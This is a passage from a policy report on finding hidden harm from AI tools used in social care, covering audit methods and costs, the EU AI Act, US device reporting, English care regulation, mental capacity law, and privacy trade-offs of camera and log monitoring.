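For entitlements, the reassessment finds errors in the decision, and the follow-up finds harm even where the assessors agree with the algorithm. A woman may get the hours of care that the rules allow and still lose weight. The assessors and the algorithm could overlook the same need, particularly if the assessors trained on the same form. Appeals add little for people who cannot make them, but one successful appeal can expose a rule that affects thousands.

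For care records, the observer can notice what a recording misses, such as a bruise or an untouched meal. Neither method is likely to reveal the bias that Rickman found, because a summary can play down a woman's needs even when every sentence in it is accurate. Parker also warns that social workers may find persistent gender bias harder to spot than a plain error. A company that can afford a third method should compare summaries of paired records that differ in only one detail.

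Hospital admissions reveal serious falls that the detector missed, and staged falls test the whole response, including the staff. These methods work less well for a person who slides slowly to the floor, isn't seriously injured and cannot tell anyone. The detector could also cause harm if staff trust it and check rooms less often at night, so the company should compare the number of night visits before and after installation.

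In conversational systems, testers can use simulated users, or personas, to try dangerous situations before a real user meets them, and real users' conversation histories can reveal problems the testers did not imagine. Cha criticises simulated tests in which the system has no memory of the user, so testers should keep each persona's account for weeks. Conversation histories cannot show whether a user has stopped seeing friends, and neither method covers an app that the person installed on their own. Interviews with relatives, for people who have them, can fill some of these gaps.

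### Cost and the burden on staff

If each record takes an hour to audit and each alarm two hours to investigate, auditing 200 records a month and investigating the alarms takes about 215 hours, or roughly one and a half full-time posts for 2,000 residents. If the software saves ten minutes of staff time per resident per week, it saves about 1,440 hours a month, and this work uses about 15% of the time saved. These figures are invented, and a company can replace them with its own after a one-month trial.

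Routine review also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note. At that speed, reviewing 2,000 summaries a month would take 150 hours. Poor drafts can cancel out the time saved by using AI. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

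Parker argues that services should set aside some of the time AI saves for checking its output. This is sensible, because carers who have to review summaries on top of a full workload will probably approve them without reading them. The company should also avoid asking the same carers to log overrides, complete surveys and help with audits in the same month. It could use data it already has wherever possible and ask each carer to do only one extra task at a time.

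A small home cannot run this programme alone. With 40 residents and the same 3% rate of harm, an auditor who checked every record would still have a 48% chance of finding no harm in a given month. Fifty such homes that use the same software could pool their audits and share the cost. The supplier is well placed to organise this because it knows all the customers. It should pay for the audits but not control them, so a council or regulator could appoint the auditor.

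### What nobody has tested

No study has tested a full programme of this kind on an AI system used with care-dependent people. The methods have worked separately, mostly on other kinds of harm, but nobody has measured how much harm they find together when AI is the cause. The sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.98 are assumptions. Parker found no independent, systematic evaluations of the transcription tools that councils already use. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use for pooling individual reports about an AI system.

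Laboratory tests of the software cannot replace a trial in real care. When Koeszegi's team tried its documentation prototype in nursing homes, it found problems that had not appeared in earlier stages of design, including tensions between care workers and residents.

A trial could randomly assign homes that already use the same AI system either to this programme or to ordinary complaints and incident reports. After a year, independent clinicians would examine a random sample of residents in both groups, without knowing which programme each home had followed, and count the harms each programme had found and those it had missed. The trial should also measure staff time and whether harm fell, since a programme could find problems that nobody then fixes.

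## Legal duties to look for harm, and the limits set by consent and privacy

Most laws on harm from products and services take effect only once somebody knows about the harm. A company may have to report a death within days but have no duty to find out whether its software contributed to one. If the people affected cannot complain, a duty to pass on reports may produce none. The European Union, the United States and England differ in how far they require anyone to look for harm.

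### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its main duties on the developers and deployers of systems that it classes as high-risk. Only some uses of AI in care qualify:

| Use of AI | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Setting entitlements | Yes, if a public authority or its contractor uses it to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them |
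| Writing and summarising records | Usually not, unless the tool also helps to judge eligibility |
| Monitoring for falls | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale |
| Conversation | Usually not, though users must be able to tell that they are talking to AI |

Some software may not count as AI under the Act. The Act's definition, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires an AI system to infer from its input how to produce its output. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A rules-based tool like Australia's might therefore set older people's funding in Europe without falling under the Act.

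#### What developers and deployers must do

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires developers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. They must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, but the article does not require them to find the people it has harmed. Much will depend on the guidance and template that the European Commission has to issue by 2 September 2027. Developers could uncover a lot of hidden harm if the template requires data on hospital admissions or an audit of people who cannot speak, but they will find little if it requires only complaints and error logs.

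Deployers have a weaker duty than developers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use, so a developer who writes sparse instructions also reduces what the deployer has to check. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also report any serious incident they have "identified", which a care home has not done if it never connects a resident's broken hip with a fall detector that failed to sound.

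A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights, among other things. Including indirect harm matters for care-dependent people. The definition could cover a woman who becomes seriously malnourished because a faulty tool removed her help at lunch, but probably not one who goes without showers. Developers must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten if someone has died. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) aims to align these reports with the OECD's incident monitoring where possible. The case of Thongbue Wongbandue entered the OECD's database only after a journalist had reported it.

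Deployers that control a system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months, which may be too short when harm is slow to appear. If a tool cuts a man's hours of care in January and his family first questions the decision at his annual review, the logs could already be deleted.

An article added to the Act in 2026 also lets deployers use sensitive data, such as health records, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary, but does not require them to do so. They can use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A council that wanted to repeat Rickman's test of care summaries would therefore have to consider synthetic records first.

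#### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as setting entitlements, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The chapter on monitoring after sale already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems and will have little effect until those rules apply.

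The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and developers can keep selling new units of an old model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A council could therefore start using an entitlement tool in 2027, almost three years before the Act's monitoring duties apply. The gap is smaller for medical devices, because EU rules from 2017 already require their manufacturers to actively gather safety data.

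### Medical device reports in the United States

American law relies mainly on manufacturers and care facilities to pass on reports of harm. Once a manufacturer learns that a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to tell the manufacturer about such a death or injury, and to tell the FDA as well if the patient died.

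These duties start when somebody suspects that a device caused harm. The FDA can order manufacturers to study certain higher-risk devices after sale, but it does so case by case. Software that decides how many hours of care a person gets generally falls outside the device rules, as do most companion apps.

In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals and nursing homes in 1990, so the rate may have risen since. At a reporting rate of 1%, a device with no reports could have harmed as many as 298 people.

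The reports that do arrive are often late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million reports and found that 71% reached the FDA within 30 days, while about 9% took more than six months. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on roughly 950 devices that use AI and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging their safety. One difficulty is that a form designed for broken equipment has no obvious place to report a model that works well on most patients but badly on a few.

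### Care standards in England

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates care services but does not assess or approve the AI they use. Its May 2026 statement, *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, instead applies the existing care regulations, which require, for example, that equipment is safe and that managers monitor risks. CQC also acknowledges in the statement that AI mistakes can be hard to spot and sometimes come to light only after someone has been harmed.

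The CQC expects services to monitor and evaluate AI output continuously, and to have systems that "recognise, report and investigate" failures. This is closer to a general duty to look for harm than the American rules are. It already applies, including to note-writing tools, whereas the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. But it sets no sample size, frequency or method, so a manager could claim to meet it by glancing at a few summaries each month or by comparing 200 of them with the original notes.

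In VODG's *AI in Adult Social Care*, an adviser to care providers doubts that the CQC has the expertise or resources to assess complex AI systems. The adviser expects inspectors to ask who approved a tool, what training staff had and how they check its decisions. A service could answer all of these questions from its policy documents, and the CQC has been criticised before for inspections that concentrated on process. An inspector would learn more by asking how many errors the service found last month, how it looked for them and, if it found none, why.

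Other English duties depend on suspicion. Care services must notify the CQC of serious injuries and allegations of abuse. Under the Care Act 2014, a council must make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult with care needs is at risk of abuse or neglect and cannot protect themselves. These duties are useful once there is a sign of harm, such as a bruise or a complaint, but they do not require anyone to look for such signs.

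#### How problems with AI travel

Lacey held the discussions with suppliers, sector bodies and councils in July and August 2026 for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, which is tracking new problems with AI in English social care. Contributors said the routes for passing on concerns were underdeveloped. Some councils had governance groups or belonged to regional networks, but access to help could depend on personal relationships, professional confidence or chance connections.

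Two councils could therefore find the same fault in the same product without either knowing the other had found it. In-house lawyers, whom staff might ask for advice, were sometimes looking for answers themselves. Contributors also found it easier to measure the time AI saved than its effect on people's wellbeing. They wanted councils to check summaries as well as transcripts for accuracy, including important omissions.

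The institute now holds quarterly sessions where councils can raise problems, and passes what it learns to the health department. This is a sensible start, although a fault found just after one session might not be raised until the next, three months later. The briefing is not a formal study, and it draws on suppliers and professionals rather than people who receive care. It describes how concerns are reported after a professional notices them, a process that misses harms nobody notices.

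### Who may decide for a person who lacks capacity

Looking for harm often means watching someone or reading what they have said. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs how others decide whether to allow this for an adult who cannot make the decision themselves.

Suppose a care home wants to put a camera in the room of a woman with advanced dementia who has had two unexplained bruises:

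1. The home first has to help her decide for herself, perhaps by showing her the camera and the picture it takes. She has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice.
2. If she cannot, the home checks whether anyone has legal authority to decide for her. This could be an attorney she appointed for health and welfare while she still had capacity, or a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection.
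3. If nobody has that authority, the person responsible for the relevant part of her care decides. In practice this may be the manager.
4. Whoever decides must act in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes, consult her family and carers where practicable, and ask whether something less restrictive would work.
5. If people still disagree about a serious matter, the court can decide.

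Being next of kin does not by itself allow the daughter to consent for her mother, though many families believe it does. The manager should ask for the daughter's views but may decide against them.

The procedure has a weakness when the aim is to detect abuse, because the decision may rest with a manager whose own staff are under suspicion. The Act protects a manager who reasonably concludes that a camera is in the woman's best interests, but it does not specifically require anyone to raise the question. If she has no family, the NHS or the council must involve an independent advocate in some of its decisions about her, such as certain long-term moves, but the Act does not specifically require one for a decision about a camera. Constant monitoring can also contribute to depriving someone of her liberty, which needs separate authorisation.

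#### Recordings and conversation logs

A decision about a person's best interests does not settle whether an organisation may use their data. British data protection law permits the use of personal data on several grounds besides consent, including a public authority's official tasks, but sets extra conditions for health information. A council may therefore be able to audit care notes without consent if the audit is necessary and proportionate. Lacey's contributors wanted guidance on when to rely on consent, when to rely on a public duty, and how to proceed when a person cannot agree or object.

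Research faces stricter rules. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an approved ethics committee must agree to research that would normally need the person's consent. The researchers must also ask a relative or, if there is none, someone else what the person would have wanted. If the person shows signs of objecting, the researchers normally have to withdraw them from the study. A university that wanted to read the chatbot histories of people with dementia could face all of these requirements, while a developer that read the same conversations as an internal safety check might face none.

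### The case against watching

People who cannot consent to a camera usually cannot object to it either, so they may lose their privacy because they are disabled. The most useful footage may also be the most humiliating, because rough handling is most likely during washing and toileting, when a camera would show the person naked to strangers. For someone who has been modest all her life, that is a harm even if she never learns of it.

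Supporters of cameras can argue that undetected abuse harms her dignity more than being seen by a stranger, and the footage from Muckamore Abbey makes this hard to dismiss. But the argument is strongest where there is already reason to suspect abuse, and it does not justify filming everyone's baths indefinitely. A microphone, or a corridor camera that shows who entered her room and when, may provide enough evidence while intruding on her much less.

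Staff also have interests at stake. A carer who feels distrusted may leave for another job, and one who fears misinterpretation may stop holding a resident's hand. Others may move their worst behaviour out of shot. But footage can also clear a carer whom a family wrongly accuses. The overall effect probably depends on who watches the footage and whether managers also use it to time staff breaks.

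Another objection is that monitoring data could later be used for other purposes. A sensor that a family accepted to detect falls also shows how often their father gets out of bed. His council could use that data to argue that he needs less help, and the supplier could want it to train its next product. Lacey's contributors wanted such data to serve proportionate care, but a family has little reason to expect this unless the contract rules out other uses. Someone without a family needs an advocate to check the contract.

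### Privacy as an excuse for not knowing

The opposite worry is that an organisation may cite privacy because it would rather not find out. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, develops this into an argument about developers of AI assistants that people use for weeks or months. A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee does. Lange argues that developers are in this position for three reasons:

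- They control how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes.
- Users cannot see or check those choices.
- Users come to rely on the assistant as they confide in it.

In Lange's view, the developer is a fiduciary because it has in effect promised to act for the user, by designing a product that appears attentive and concerned. Power and reliance are not enough by themselves, since employers have power over their staff without being fiduciaries.

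A fiduciary's duty of care includes finding out what she needs to know. Lange concludes from this that a developer that could detect a gradual pattern of harm but doesn't has wronged its users, even if it could not have prevented the harm. A user who reads her own conversations one at a time is unlikely to notice that she has slowly become more isolated, while the developer can see the change across months of data.

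A developer could then use privacy as a loophole by building a system in which nobody can see such patterns and presenting this as protection for users. Under Lange's approach, a design chosen to protect privacy legitimately limits the duty to know, but one chosen to avoid knowing breaches that duty. Developers should document their reasons for the design, and outside reviewers with no commercial ties should be able to examine the decision and publish what they find.

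#### Objections to the argument

A company may encrypt chats both to protect users from hackers and to avoid learning about harm. Its motives are hard to establish, since the minutes of a meeting will probably mention only the hackers. Its actions would be easier to judge. A company that cannot read encrypted chats can still test the product with invented users, interview willing users and relatives, and accept reports from carers. If it encrypts everything and does none of this, its appeal to privacy is not very convincing.

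Lange concedes that a duty to know gives developers more power over users, since it requires them to watch people more closely. The paper notes the conflict with privacy but doesn't resolve it. This is a serious gap for companion apps, where the company that would read a lonely user's conversations to protect him may also profit from keeping him talking. Lange's proposal to separate the staff responsible for engagement from those responsible for users' welfare would help if outsiders could verify the separation.

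Lange also assumes that people chose to use the assistant, and does not extend the argument to settings where they depend on others. A resident whose notes pass through an AI system made no such choice and may not know that the system exists. The case for a duty to know seems at least as strong for her, because she is even less able to protect herself. The duty would fall partly on the care company, since Lange assigns each duty to whoever has the relevant control, and the company decides which notes to check. But this is a moral duty, and regulators cannot enforce it until a law or contract contains something similar.

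### Ways to look without watching everyone

One compromise is for reviewers to look at only a small random sample of the footage or records. Suppose a company has 2,000 residents, and carers shout at 60 of them once a day each, at random times and within range of a camera. If reviewers watch a random ten minutes of each resident's footage a month, which takes about 333 hours, they have a 34% chance of seeing at least one incident in a month and a 92% chance over six months. Sampling can show that the company has a problem, but each of the 60 victims has less than a 1% chance that reviewers will see their mistreatment in a given month. Strangers also see a little of all 2,000 residents' lives.

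Delayed review protects more people's privacy. The system records, but nobody watches the footage unless something happens, such as an unexplained injury. Otherwise it is deleted after a fixed time. If staff find a bruise on a woman whose skin was clear three days earlier, a reviewer has 72 hours of footage to check, which takes nine hours at the eightfold speed used at Muckamore. Nobody looks at the other residents. Keeping footage for 30 days would be long enough for a fracture that doctors discover a week after a fall. Thirty days would be too short for slow weight loss, but weight records are better evidence of that.

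Delayed review depends on a trigger, such as an unexplained bruise. It can miss abuse that leaves no mark, such as shouting, and a manager who controls the footage can decide that a bruise needs no explanation. Also reviewing a small random sample of footage deals with the first problem. Independent custody helps with the second. An outside body holds the footage, decides when to open it and records every viewing, so the home can't delete evidence or browse through it. Some British care homes have paid outside firms to review their footage, but a firm that depends on the home for its fee is only partly independent. It would be better for a council or regulator to appoint the firm.

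In some places, families can hold the footage themselves. Texas lets a nursing home resident, or in some cases her guardian or legal representative, put a camera in her room if any roommate consents. This takes the decision away from the manager, but it does not help a resident who has nobody to act for her.

A developer can look for harm in grouped summaries of conversation logs, as Sharma and colleagues did. This protects users' privacy but makes it hard to help a particular user who is in danger. A person with early dementia who still has the capacity to decide could name in advance someone the developer may alert, and choose what would justify an alert.
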